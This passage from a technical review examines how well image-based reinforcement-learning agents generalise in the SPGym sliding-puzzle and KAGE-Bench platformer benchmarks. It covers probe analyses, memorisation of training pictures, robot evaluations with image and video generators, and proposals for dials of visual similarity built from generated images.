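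A third method is to work out which patches fit together by comparing their edges, as a person does with a new jigsaw. The knowledge this requires does not grow with *p*, so an agent that had mastered it would solve the hundredth picture as easily as the tenth. No result in the table shows this pattern. But an agent trained on a handful of pictures has little reason to learn edge matching, because memorizing a short list of patches earns the same reward. In their conference slides, de Oliveira and colleagues conclude that agents "seem to memorize specific visual features". The growing difficulty is consistent with this, although tests on unseen photographs are a more direct check.

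### Reading the tile positions out of the network

The team also looked inside the trained agents with linear probes. A linear probe is a small classifier that tests what information a network's internal numbers contain:

1. Take a trained agent and freeze its encoder, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Feed it images of the puzzle and record the list of numbers it produces for each one.
3. Train a single layer of weights to predict the true arrangement of tiles from those numbers. The simulator supplies the right answers.
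4. Measure how often the predictions are correct.

The probe is deliberately limited to one layer, so if it can recover the tile positions, the encoder has already done most of the interpretation of the picture. The team probed only PPO and SAC agents, so there are no probe results for DreamerV3, the algorithm that coped best.

| Pictures in pool | PPO, probe accuracy | SAC, probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
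| 1 | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| 5 | 96.4% | 97.6% |
| 10 | 87.8% | 93.3% |
| 20 | 67.0% | 80.7% |
| 30 | – | 66.7% |
| 50 | – | 55.5% |

Accuracy fell steadily as the pool of images grew. If these percentages are accuracies for individual squares, the loss is larger than it looks, because the agent needs to read the whole board correctly. If errors are independent, an agent with 87.8 per cent accuracy per square would read all nine squares correctly 31 per cent of the time, and one with 67.0 per cent accuracy would do so 3 per cent of the time.

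De Oliveira and colleagues then compared probe accuracy with the number of steps needed to reach 80 per cent success, across all the PPO and SAC agents, including variants with add-on learning methods. Agents with higher probe accuracy tended to learn faster. The correlation was −0.81, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 no relationship. They report a probability of about 1 in 10¹³ that chance would produce so strong a correlation.

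### Does poor representation cause the slow learning?

The designers chose *p* and held the dynamics and the reward fixed, so the extra pictures caused the slower learning. The correlation is meant to support a narrower, less certain claim, that learning slows because the encoder fails to represent the tiles.

Pool size confounds the correlation between probe accuracy and the number of steps, because adding pictures lowers the first and raises the second. The two would be correlated across pool sizes even if neither affected the other, so it is fairer to compare agents trained on pools of the same size. Averages for the 37 combinations of method and pool size in the appendix give an overall correlation of −0.77, close to the published figure. Across the 11 methods, the correlation is only −0.45 with one picture, −0.28 with five and −0.58 with ten. All three have the expected sign, but none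 passes the usual 5 per cent test, which with 11 points requires a correlation stronger than about −0.60. The published p-value is also too small, because its calculation treats results for the same method at several pool sizes as independent.

Individual comparisons show the same pattern. PPO with ten pictures had a probe accuracy of 87.8 per cent and solved 47 per cent of puzzles, whereas SAC with 20 pictures had a probe accuracy of 80.7 per cent and solved 98 per cent. The probe accuracies may not be comparable, since PPO's shared encoder outputs 512 numbers and SAC's outputs 3,136, which would give SAC's probe more inputs. Even so, an agent clearly needs more than readable tile positions to solve the puzzles.

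Better representation could be partly a result of good play as well as a cause of it. The team probed agents after training, and an agent that solves puzzles sees more nearly finished boards and gets clearer feedback about them, which may improve its encoder.

Researchers who study language models have met the same problem. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that early work largely assumed that a network uses the information a probe finds in it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that later layers may never use the property that a probe decodes. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) describes the reverse error, in which a linear probe can fail even though the information is there, because the network has packed so many features into the same numbers. SAC's 55.5 per cent with 50 pictures therefore doesn't prove that its encoder had lost the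 information about the tiles.

Some evidence suggests that probe results predict performance in reinforcement learning. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of pretraining encoders on nine Atari games. The better a probe could predict from an encoder's output whether a reward was present, the better the agent tended to play, with a rank correlation of 0.782. The correlation was weaker, at 0.527, for probes that predict game variables such as object positions, which is the kind SPGym uses.

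Good probe results do not guarantee good control, as one navigation task shows. *LeWorldModel* (2026) introduced a method that learns to predict the consequences of actions from images and plans with those predictions. It did worse than two rival methods on the simplest of its four tasks, in which a dot moves between two rooms. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt the method and found that a linear probe explained 99.8 per cent of the variation in the dot's position. The probe was equally accurate on a version whose predictor had failed to converge and on one whose prediction error was 36 times lower. Singh trained each version only once, but the probe's accuracy clearly did not show whether the predictor worked.

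*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, then testing them by intervening in the network. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) did this for an agent that plays a box-pushing puzzle. The researchers trained probes to detect the agent's planned directions, edited its activations to change the probes' output, and counted how often its action changed to match. The same method would work in SPGym, where a researcher could edit an agent's encoding of a board so that the probe's output shows two tiles swapped, then check whether the agent's move suits the swapped board.

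The trouble might also lie in the connection between the convolutional layers and the dense layers that follow. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the poor results of image-based agents with enlarged networks mainly to this connection. In SPGym's PPO and SAC agents, it has 1.6 million weights, compared with about 76,000 in the convolutional layers.

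Giving an agent a good encoder from the start would test the claim more directly. De Oliveira and colleagues tried something close to this by starting PPO with an encoder that another PPO agent had trained on the same ten pictures. It reached 80 per cent success after 9.17 million steps instead of 9.73 million. The gain was small, but that encoder probably identified the tiles imperfectly too. A stronger test would use the simulator's record of tile positions to train an encoder on all 100 pictures until a probe could recover every board correctly from its output, then freeze the encoder and train only the policy. If PPO then learned about as fast as it does with one picture, the encoder would be the bottleneck.

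## Do agents cope with images they were not trained on?

An agent that has learned to fit patches together by their edges will cope with a new picture, but one that has memorised where each patch of its training pictures belongs will fail. De Oliveira and colleagues ran two tests that help tell these agents apart. The easier one alters the look of the training pictures, and the harder one uses photographs the agent has never seen.

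### Familiar pictures, altered

In the easier test, a program crops the image, shifts it slightly, turns it grey, swaps its colour channels, inverts its brightness or varies its colours at random. These changes are nuisance variation because they don't change any patch's home square. Each agent played 100 puzzles under each change. The table gives the standard agents' success rates in per cent.

| Pictures in pool | SAC, training pictures | SAC, altered | SAC, new photographs | PPO, training pictures | PPO, altered | PPO, new photographs |
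|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 45 | 0.0 | 100 | 49 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 100 | 58 | 0.0 | 86 | 53 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 46 | 0.0 | 47 | 34 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 98 | 35 | 0.0 | 12 | 12 | 0.0 |
| 30 | 47 | 19 | 0.0 | – | – | – |
| 50 | 7 | 6 | 0.0 | – | – | – |

SAC kept about half its success with up to ten pictures. The paper gives only the average over all the changes, so it is unclear which of them caused the drop. The average may also overstate how well the agents cope, because the paper's list of changes includes leaving the image unaltered. If the average includes that entry, an agent that solved every training puzzle but failed under all six real changes would still score 14 per cent.

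De Oliveira and colleagues conclude that agents trained on larger pools of pictures cope worse with altered ones. The bottom rows of the table are weak evidence for this, since SAC trained on 50 pictures almost never succeeded even on unaltered ones. Three variants of SAC provide better evidence because they still solved every training puzzle with ten pictures. RAD recolours the stored images during training, CURL teaches the encoder to match altered copies of the same image, and SAC-AE adds a network that reconstructs the image from the encoder's output. When the pool grew from one picture to ten, success on altered pictures fell from 62 to 30 per cent for RAD, from 76 to 37 for CURL and from 78 to 55 for SAC-AE.

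The team suggests that agents with small pools learn features closer to the structure of the task. A simpler explanation is that ten pictures contain 80 patches, while one contains eight. An agent may need finer colour differences to tell 80 patches apart, and the alterations destroy these differences.

The team also found a correlation of −0.81 between success on altered pictures and the number of steps an agent needs to learn the puzzle, so fast learners seemed to be more robust. Much of this correlation probably comes from agents that never learned the puzzle and so did badly on both measures. With one training picture, all 11 methods solved every training puzzle, and the correlation in the team's figures is only −0.07. With ten pictures, RAD learned faster than the other PPO and SAC methods. But it did worse on altered pictures than the three other methods that solved every training puzzle,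 even though its training had included grey and colour-swapped images.

### New photographs

The agents almost always failed on new photographs. Of the 37 combinations of method and pool size, 24 had a success rate of 0.0 per cent, and the highest rate was 1.3 per cent, with an error margin of 2.6 points. De Oliveira and colleagues attribute the few successes to puzzles that happened to start close to the solution. The clearest example is SAC trained on 20 photographs, which solved 98 per cent of puzzles made from those photographs and none made from new ones.

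These results support the memorisation account, but they cover a narrower range of training than the paper's wording suggests. The team writes that even agents trained on up to 100 photographs failed on new ones. However, only DreamerV3 trained on that many, and according to the appendix, the team did not compute its scores on new photographs because its code made that difficult. How DreamerV3, the best of the three algorithms, would do on them is therefore unknown, and the largest training set for which a competent agent was tested on new photographs is 20.

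### Thirty-four changes to one game

Cherepanov and colleagues tested the other kind of change, in which the agent can ignore whatever is new. They trained PPO agents from scratch for each of KAGE-Bench's 34 pairs of training and test conditions, and counted an episode as a success if the character covered the required 490 units in time. The table gives averages for the six groups of pairs, using the best score each run reached during training. Relative loss is the drop in success divided by success under the training conditions, so a fall from 0.83 to 0.11 is a loss of about 87 per cent.

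| What changes | Pairs | Success, training → test | Relative loss of success | Distance, training → test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters over the whole image | 9 | 0.83 → 0.11 | 86.8% | 431 → 381 |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 → 0.16 | 80.5% | 426 → 338 |
| Colour of the platforms (layout) | 1 | 0.86 → 0.32 | 62.8% | 452 → 434 |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 → 0.42 | 53.3% | 463 → 323 |
| Distractors (other moving figures) | 6 | 0.81 → 0.56 | 30.9% | 413 → 397 |
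| The character's own appearance | 5 | 0.76 → 0.60 | 21.1% | 397 → 387 |

Results varied widely within each group. The agent lost at least 92 per cent of its success in the five background pairs where it had trained on plain black, and less than 19 per cent in the other five. Distractors of 27 kinds of animated character walking about the level did not reduce success, but seven moving shapes that looked exactly like the agent's own character cut it from 0.75 to 0.06.

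The ranking of the groups also depends on how strong the designers made each change. Several filters are extreme. The edge-darkening filter runs at strength 10, though a comment in the configuration file gives the expected range as roughly 0 to 1, and the contrast filter runs at 128, where 1 would leave the image unchanged. Chance also affects the ranking. All nine filter pairs list the same unfiltered game as their training condition, yet their average training success ranges from 0.60 to 1.00. Cherepanov and colleagues describe the ranking as a property of their benchmark and this kind of agent. The layout figure deserves the least weight because it comes from a single pair, in which cyan platforms change to red.

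### How an agent can move well and still fail

Under the filters, the average distance fell by only 12 per cent while success fell by 87 per cent, because the success threshold is very close to the best possible run. The character advances about one unit per time step, so even a perfect run covers only about 500 units. An agent that makes no progress for 20 of the 500 steps covers about 480 units, 4 per cent less than perfect, and fails. The clearest example is the edge-darkening filter, which cut the average distance from 416 to 407 and success from 0.80 to 0.16.

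The return is hard to interpret for a related reason. The game has no bonus for finishing. Under the default settings, the agent earns 0.2 for each unit of new ground and pays 0.1 per time step, 10 per jump and 5 for each step without horizontal progress. A perfect run with six jumps earns

0.2 × 500 − 0.1 × 500 − 10 × 6 = −10,

which is close to the best training averages. Compare two imperfect runs:

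- A run with ten unnecessary jumps that still covers 500 units earns 100 − 50 − 160 = −110, and it succeeds.
- A run with six jumps that stands still for 20 steps and covers 480 units earns 96 − 50 − 60 − 100 = −114, and it fails.

Both returns look good next to the −3,892 that a random player earns. The same ambiguity appears in the experiments, where similar drops in return came with very different drops in success. Swapping one background photograph for another lowered the return by 170 and success from 0.94 to 0.85. Adding heavy speckle lowered the return by 210 and success from 0.90 to 0.13.

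Changing the colours randomly at every step raised the average distance from 407 to 421, but success fell from 0.80 to 0.07. The training figures are consistent with eight runs that finished and two that got stuck after about 44 units. The flickering colours may have freed the stuck agents by changing their choices often enough, while disrupting the precise timing that the other eight had learned.

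The ranking of the groups depends on the measure. Measured by distance, backgrounds did the most harm, with a loss of 30 per cent, and filters came third. Success is the better measure for tasks that have no value unless completed, but it exaggerates the effect of small hesitations. Cherepanov and colleagues report distance, return and success together, so readers can distinguish a policy that has collapsed from one that is slightly too slow.

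### Why more pictures help in one benchmark and not in the other

In KAGE-Bench, agents trained on three background photographs did as well on an unfamiliar one as on the ones they had trained on. Their success rate was 0.77 in training and 0.78 in the test with one character, and 0.97 and 0.98 with another. In SPGym, agents trained on 20 photographs solved no puzzles with new photographs.

The photographs in KAGE-Bench help less than they seem to, because agents trained on just one photograph lost only 8 to 10 per cent of their success on another. Plain colours give stronger evidence that variety in training helps. When the background became purple, lime or indigo, success fell from 0.90 to 0.01 for agents trained on black, but only from 0.80 to 0.65 for agents trained on red, green and blue.

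A natural explanation is that an agent can ignore the background but needs the tile pictures to solve the task. It needs no new knowledge to ignore a fourth background, but a twenty-first photograph has eight new patches that it must learn to place.

SPGym tests the same agents on both of its tiers, with the same networks, image pools and training, so comparing the tiers gives a partial check on whether new content makes agents fail. SAC trained on ten pictures solved 46 per cent of puzzles when it could ignore the change to the image, such as a shift or a crop, and none when it had to read a new photograph. The comparison is imperfect because a new photograph also changes the image more than a shift or a crop does.

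Training an agent to disregard changes in appearance provides a second check, since it should help only with changes that are irrelevant to the task. Cherepanov and colleagues retrained PPO on eight of the hardest KAGE-Bench pairs with randomly coloured blocks pasted over parts of the image, and results improved on seven of them. With the seven look-alike shapes, for example, success under test conditions rose from 0.06 to 0.34. On the eighth pair, which has red platforms, success fell from 0.32 to 0.04.

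Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, obtained a larger gain on simulated robots, again without a pretrained encoder. Their agent learns a model of the task from unaltered scenes and plans with it. During training, a program blends other images into half of the frames, and the model must make the same predictions from a blended frame as from a nearly clean one. The team tested the agent under seven kinds of distraction, including some absent from training. Its average return on six control tasks was 778, compared with 599 for the same planning method without the added training. On four tasks with robot arms, the average rose from 40 to 132. Leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the results lowers the latter average to 59, so a minority of good results accounts for much of this gain.

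RAD, the comparable method in SPGym, scored 0.0 per cent on new photographs at every pool size. The explanation predicts this failure, but SPGym differs from these benchmarks in other ways that could also account for it.

An agent may need only three examples to learn to ignore backgrounds, but a training pool of thousands of photographs to learn to match patch edges. In preliminary runs with pools that large, DreamerV3 failed to learn the puzzle. These experiments don't show how an agent that had mastered a pool of 1,000 photographs would handle new ones.

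The PPO agents in both benchmarks use three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 64 filters, followed by a layer of 512 units. The connection to that last layer has about 4.7 million weights in KAGE-Bench, which uses larger images, and 1.6 million in SPGym. The network's design probably matters more than its size. Each convolutional filter compares only nearby pixels, but two patches that belong side by side may sit in opposite corners of a scrambled SPGym board. A network that easily memorises 20 pictures may therefore be badly suited to matching distant edges.

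KAGE-Bench agents trained for 25 million steps, and SPGym agents for at most 10 million. The SPGym team often stopped successful runs earlier to test agents before their encoders became too specialised, so it is unclear whether longer training would have helped.

In KAGE-Bench, a policy that ignores the image and only moves right and jumps finishes more than half of its episodes. No such policy exists for SPGym's scrambled photographs, so an agent that cannot interpret them has no blind strategy to use instead.

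An experiment that changed only the type of variation would separate these possibilities better. *Discrete World Models via Regularization* (2026) uses a sliding puzzle that could serve this purpose, though it studies learning a model of the puzzle rather than learning to play it. The tiles show handwritten digits, with a new handwriting sample for every tile at every step. The test uses samples absent from training. The player must read the tiles, but a 3 belongs in the same square whoever wrote it. If PPO and SAC agents coped with new handwriting and still failed on new photographs, the obstacle would be that photographs have no fixed rule linking what a tile shows to where it belongs. Failure on both would point to the networks or the training.

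### Agents that have already seen many pictures

All the agents above learned to process images while training on the task itself. A person solving a new picture puzzle relies on years of looking at dogs, skies and faces, so a fairer test would start with an encoder or model already trained on such images.

De Oliveira and colleagues trained some PPO agents that started with an encoder taken from another PPO agent. These agents never exceeded 0.9 per cent on new photographs. The encoder had learned only from the same kind of puzzle, so the result is weak evidence about encoders trained on millions of varied photographs.

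In *MentisOculi*, Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) gave picture puzzles to multimodal models, which are large models trained on both text and images. They adapted SPGym's puzzle generator and took the pictures from ImageNet. They varied where the gap belongs in the solved picture, because always putting it in the bottom-right corner makes shortcuts possible. The puzzles have five levels, requiring from one to five moves, with 30 puzzles per level. The model sees the scrambled picture once and writes out all its moves without seeing the board again.

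Only Gemini 3 reliably beat chance at the easiest level on more than one of the benchmark's five kinds of puzzle. At level 5, every model scored at or below chance. But the models are held to a stricter standard than the chance baseline. In the sliding puzzle, a model succeeds only if its moves end at the solved picture, whereas the chance figure counts any random sequence of six moves that passes through the solution at some point. Zeller and colleagues found that scores below chance came mainly from models that stopped too early.

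It is also unclear whether the models failed to interpret the picture or failed to plan, because the team did not test them on a text description of the sliding puzzle. The team did run this test on another puzzle, in which the player moves cars to let one out of a crowded car park. Given a text description with exact coordinates, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 performed about as well as people, so their difficulty with that puzzle was in working from the image. The models date from late 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones, so these scores do not show what current models can do.

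Several other benchmarks give multimodal models sliding puzzles but remove the part that the SPGym agents failed at. *Uni-MMMU* (2025), *iVISPAR* (2025) and *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) supply the solved arrangement along with the scrambled one, and use coloured tiles or simple shapes instead of pieces of a photograph. The model has to match and plan, but doesn't have to work out what the finished picture should look like.

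*SSL-R1* (2026) trains multimodal models on the missing skill alone, putting nine shuffled tiles of an image back in order with no sliding moves to plan. A model trained this way could then play SPGym one move at a time, seeing the board after each move as the PPO and SAC agents do. Testing it on new photographs would show whether experience with many pictures is enough to solve the puzzle where agents trained from scratch failed.

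## Can generated images set the degree of visual similarity?

SPGym tests generalisation with pictures that are either nearly identical to the training photographs or unrelated to them. Agents often coped with recoloured or shifted versions of the training photographs but almost never with new photographs, and no test in between shows how different a picture can be before they fail. Image generators could supply those intermediate tests, since they can produce pictures with many degrees of resemblance to a given one. De Oliveira and colleagues propose using them this way, and have already tried generated pictures on the tiles.

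### Synthetic pictures on the tiles

The team repeated its training runs with pictures from DiffusionDB, a public collection of images generated by text-to-image models. PPO, SAC and DreamerV3 each trained on pools of 1, 5 and 10 pictures, with five runs per setting. The team reported the results as learning curves, which plot success against training steps, without a table of numbers. The curves closely resemble those for ImageNet, and larger pools slow each algorithm's learning in much the same way.

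This is good evidence that the slowdown isn't specific to photographs. But SAC and DreamerV3 still solved every puzzle with a pool of ten photographs, so pools of up to ten can't show whether they would fail at the same pool sizes with generated pictures as with photographs.

De Oliveira and colleagues go further and conclude that visual diversity, rather than what the pictures depict, makes the task hard. Their comparison is too weak to support this, because both collections depict many kinds of recognisable things and ten pictures drawn at random from either have little in common. Testing the role of content would require something like pools of meaningless textures, while the role of similarity could be tested by comparing ten variations on one picture with ten unrelated pictures. The team never varied similarity, so fine control over it remains a proposal.

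The end points of the similarity comparison are already known for photographs. Ten copies of one picture are equivalent to a pool of one, and SAC needed roughly five or six times as many steps to learn ten unrelated pictures as to learn one. Testing pools of increasingly different variations would show how the number of steps rises between these end points.

De Oliveira and colleagues also hope that generating images on demand would remove the need for storage and give unlimited variety. Neither advantage seems large here. An uncompressed 84 × 84 colour image takes about 21 kilobytes, so a million of them fit in 21 gigabytes. Generating a new image for every episode would give an endless pool, but DreamerV3 already failed to learn from 10,000 images.

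### How to build a similarity dial

A designer could also vary the distance between the training pictures and the test pictures, to find out how far an agent's skill extends. That requires a way to measure the distance between two pictures, and there are several:

- Pixel distance compares the colours at each position, for example by taking the square root of the average squared difference. It is simple and anyone can reproduce it. But sliding a pattern of black and white stripes sideways by one stripe swaps every black pixel for a white one, and a person would hardly notice.
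- Perceptual distance compares the internal responses of a pretrained network to the two pictures. The best-known version, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), weights the differences to match people's judgements of which pictures look alike.
- Embedding distance condenses each picture into one list of numbers, *f*(*x*), with a pretrained network, and measures the angle between the lists: d(*x*, *y*) = 1 − cos( *f*(*x*), *f*(*y*) ).

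The distance from a whole training pool can then be the distance to its nearest member, D(*x*) = minᵢ d(*x*, *x*ᵢ).

These measures can give very different results on a sliding puzzle. Suppose the test picture is the mirror image of a training photograph of a dog on grass. Many embedding networks give the two pictures nearly identical embeddings because their content is the same. But every patch from the left column now belongs in the right column, so an agent that had memorised where each patch goes would put the tiles in the wrong places. The pixel distance between the two pictures would be large, which better reflects the agent's difficulty.

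With a distance chosen, the procedure could run as follows.

1. Train agents on a fixed pool, and keep only pool sizes at which they solve nearly all the training puzzles. An agent that fails on familiar pictures has no skill to lose.
2. Generate candidate pictures. One method is to change the prompt by degrees, from a brown dog on grass to a grey dog on sand to a boat at sea. Another is to edit the training pictures with a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step. The designer adds noise to a training picture and lets the model clean it up. More noise leaves the model freer to depart from the original.
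3. Measure each candidate's distance from the pool, and group the candidates by that distance. The generator's own settings are a poor substitute, because the same edit strength may barely touch one picture and transform another.
4. Look at a sample from each group, and check that a second distance measure puts the groups in the same order.
5. Add a control group of training pictures that the generator has redrawn with as little change as possible. If success drops there, the cause is the generator's style or errors.
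6. Stop all learning, give the agents the same scrambles at every distance, and plot success against distance. The test pictures should be ones that neither the agents nor the designer used while setting up the experiment.

Each group needs many pictures, because if an agent either can or cannot read a given picture, playing ten scrambles of it adds little information. If the agent solves half the pictures, the standard error of its success rate is about 16 percentage points with ten pictures and 5 with 100.

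An agent that recognises memorised patches should do well on images near the pool and fail beyond some distance from it, while one that matches patch edges should succeed at any distance, as long as the images are still continuous scenes. A single score on new photographs cannot show how gradually performance drops with distance.

Evidence from robotics suggests that visual distance is informative about success. *Beyond End-Task Success* (2026) paired recorded robot experiences with new scenes and compared the visual distances of successful and failed pairs. For policies that use images, a randomly chosen successful pair had a smaller distance than a randomly chosen failed pair 85 to 96 per cent of the time when the scenes differed in appearance, and 70 to 91 per cent when they differed in layout. However, visual distance was a weak guide to which experience to reuse. A dial for visual similarity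 may therefore produce a clear overall trend but be of little use for comparing two images at similar distances.

### A working dial for image classifiers

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, built something close to this dial for image classifiers, which name the object in a picture. They started from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and chose 100 kinds of object and 14 kinds of change, such as snow, fog and a cartoon style. For each combination they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that pushes the generated picture towards the change. If θ stands for the model's original weights, the adapted model uses

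θ\* = θ + *s* · θ_LoRA,

and the number *s* is the dial. The adapter acts only during the last 75 per cent of the denoising steps. By then the model has settled the rough layout, so the object mostly keeps its shape while its appearance changes.

The team tested more than 40 classifiers on 192,168 pictures, covering five strengths of each change and the unchanged versions. The classifiers' ranking sometimes depended on the strength. When the pictures were made to look more like paintings, a standard vision transformer beat its rivals at low strength but lost to them at high strength. Errors built up gradually under snow but clustered around *s* = 1.5 for cartoons. Neither result would have shown up in a benchmark with a single strength.

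Changing a picture too much can destroy the object in it, so the team needed a filter for spoiled pictures. The usual choice is CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a caption. On hand-labelled pictures, a CLIP filter removed 90 per cent of the spoiled ones but also 36 per cent of the good ones. Those good pictures tended to be hard to classify, so removing them made a classifier look more robust than it was. A combined filter also compared each picture with its unchanged original, using CLIP and DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions. It removed 88 per cent of the spoiled pictures and only 12 per cent of the good ones.

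The generator also affected the scores when the dial was at zero. A standard classifier correctly labelled 68 per cent of pictures from ordinary Stable Diffusion and 74 per cent of pictures from a version the team tuned to imitate ImageNet. The control group of redrawn training pictures would reveal this kind of difference.

### Dials that need no generator

Existing reinforcement learning benchmarks have simpler controls. The Distracting Control Suite sets colour and camera distractions on scales from 0 to 1, but most settings are too hard to be useful. Its "easy" benchmark uses 0.1 for both with four background videos, and its "medium" one uses 0.2 with eight. Stone and colleagues report that QT-Opt with random cropping averaged 820 without distractions, 343 on the easy benchmark with moving distractions and 103 on the medium one. The scales also have no common unit, so 0.2 for camera and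 0.2 for colour may not be equally large changes. Measuring both with the same image distance would at least allow a comparison.

The suite's background setting changes the number of videos but not how much they differ. When agents trained on more videos, their scores on those videos fell, while their scores on 30 unseen videos rose at first and then levelled off. The experiment did not sort the unseen videos by similarity to the training ones, so it is unclear whether scores levelled off later on the more similar videos.

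KAGE-Bench also varies the number of distractors. In one series, Cherepanov and colleagues trained agents without distractors and then tested them with 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 moving shapes identical to the agent's character. Success fell progressively as the number grew. Because the shapes always match the character exactly, the series measures the effect of crowding rather than similarity. A test of similarity would keep seven shapes and move their colour away from the character's teal in steps, which KAGE-Env's palette of 21 colours would allow in a coarse form. An existing test hints that less similar shapes would do less harm. Indigo circles, which share the character's shape but not its colour, cut success from 0.99 to 0.57, a much smaller loss than the seven exact look-alikes caused.

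KAGE-Bench's results on widening sets of background colours need the most careful reading because each score averages success on black, the training colour, with success on the colours added to the test. The table shows how this averaging affects two imaginary policies. Policy A succeeds on 90 per cent of black episodes and 7 per cent of the others, like the KAGE-Bench agents trained on black and tested on purple. Policy B succeeds on 60 per cent of black episodes and 20 per cent of the others.

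| Colours in the test | Share of episodes on black | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 60% |
| 2 | 50% | 49% | 40% |
| 3 | 33% | 35% | 33% |
| 4 | 25% | 28% | 30% |
| 5 | 20% | 24% | 28% |

The mixing can reverse a ranking. Policy A scores higher with up to three colours and Policy B with four or more, although Policy B is almost three times as good on unfamiliar backgrounds however many colours are used. If the score on black, S₁, is available, a reader can undo the mixing. With *n* colours and a mixed score S*ₙ*, the average on the unfamiliar colours is (*n*S*ₙ* − S₁)/(*n* − 1). For Policy A with five colours, that is (5 × 23.6 − 90)/4, or 7 per cent. Publishing a score for each colour would be simpler.

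### Edited scenes for testing robots

The use of generated images as test conditions is most advanced in robotics, where arranging real scenes is slow and expensive. Robot policies also need such tests, because small visual changes can make them fail. *ReShoot* (2026) found that changing a single visual attribute, such as a colour, could break a policy trained on recorded demonstrations. Training on generated versions of the recordings raised the success rate under colour changes to 42.9 per cent on one robot and 47.5 per cent on another.

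Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tried to predict such failures without running the robot in the altered scene. Their method, RoboART, uses edited images and a distance:

1. An image model, Imagen 3, edits photographs from the robot's cameras according to an instruction, for example to turn the table blue or to add a person nearby. It makes four versions of each.
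2. A model that reads both images and text picks the version that follows the instruction best, or rejects all four.
3. The policy's own network converts each edited image into an embedding, and the program averages the distances to the nearest training images.
4. The program counts the share of edited images that lie beyond a threshold, and predicts that the policy will fail that often.

The team sets the threshold so that the share of ordinary images beyond it roughly matches the policy's normal failure rate. If the policy normally succeeds 65 per cent of the time, about 35 per cent of ordinary images should lie beyond the threshold. If 80 of 100 images with a blue table then lie beyond it, the predicted success rate with a blue table is 20 per cent.

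More than 500 trials on a real robot arm tested the predictions for two policies under 12 changes. The rank correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, with average errors of 10 and 19 percentage points. With roughly 20 trials per change, chance alone could produce errors of about 10 points. The method correctly predicted that a different table height would reduce success far more than a person standing close by. But changing the height also moves the objects relative to the camera, so that test altered more than appearance.

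The team also ran the distance step on real photographs of the altered scenes. The rank correlations were 0.6 and 0.8, and the errors were about 20 points, so real photographs gave no clear advantage. There were far fewer real photographs than edited images, which makes the comparison noisy.

RoboART covers only the start of an episode and doesn't simulate the robot's movements. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) simulates the whole eight-second episode in a video model. An image editor changes the first frame, and a version of the video model Veo 2 fills in the robot's other three camera views. Another version predicts the following frames from the movements that the policy commands, and the policy responds to those frames. People then judge whether the policy succeeded.

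The team tested four kinds of change and recreated the edited scenes with real objects to check the predictions. For its best policy, the simulator predicted that small and large soft toys on the table would lower success least, a coloured cloth more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. The real robot's results followed the same order. The correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.86, though it covers only a handful of conditions. The unfamiliar object was also the only change relevant to the task, since the robot had to recognise it but could ignore the cloth and the toys. In one case, the team told the policy to put a pink brush in a bowl, and it reached for a banana.

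This design lacks the fixed dynamics of SPGym and KAGE-Bench, because the video model generates both the images and the results of each action. An edit that should affect only appearance might also change how an object slips or falls. In the Veo simulator, objects sometimes appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was touching something else, and predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

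Other video models err in the opposite direction. Both models compared in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were on the real robot, and *GigaWorld-1* (2026) found that the baseline models often overestimated success. *DreamTrue* (2026) shows how this happens, as its baseline models sometimes generated a completed task after the gripper had failed to grasp the object. A straight line fitted to their predictions gives 18 per cent for a policy with a true success rate of 10 per cent, and 91 per cent for one with a true rate of 90 per cent, so the models mainly overrate weak policies. *DreamTrue*'s own model cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points over 24 conditions.

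A generator is safer to use when it changes only the appearance and a physics simulator computes the movements. *SPIE* (2025) took a similar approach, using image editing to make a simulated drawer-opening task look more realistic for policies trained on real robots. Putting a generated picture on SPGym's tiles is safer still, because the program that moves the tiles never uses the picture.

### How a generated dial can mislead

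An edit meant to change only an image's appearance can also change the correct action. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that altering a cup's shape, unlike recolouring a counter, may invalidate a recorded grasp. Stronger edits are more likely to cause this problem, and designers also expect them to lower success by making the images harder, so the two effects can be confused. Filtering out images that no longer match the correct action helps, but a filter that also discards hard images flattens the performance curve, as the CLIP filter did for classifiers.

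The generator may also get worse at large distances. *XEWorld* (2026) tested a video model on five robots, each time leaving one out of training. The model's LPIPS error tended to be larger when the held-out robot looked less like the training robots, with a correlation of 0.81. If an agent fails on the most distant images, the cause could be unfamiliar content or poor image generation. Testing the agent on redrawn training images does not settle this, since the generator performs best on those. A few real photographs at the same measured distances would be a better check.

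A generated picture may be new to an agent but ordinary to its pretrained encoder, because image generators and encoders such as CLIP learn from similar collections of web pictures. The agent would then succeed at every setting of the dial, and the designer might wrongly expect it to succeed in a real workshop with unusual lighting. Using the same encoder to measure distance makes this worse, because pictures that the encoder confuses would count as close together. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that biases in CLIP's training data can affect their dial, so the intended change is not always the only cause of a failure. Agents trained from scratch, as in SPGym's main experiments, avoid the problem of a familiar encoder.

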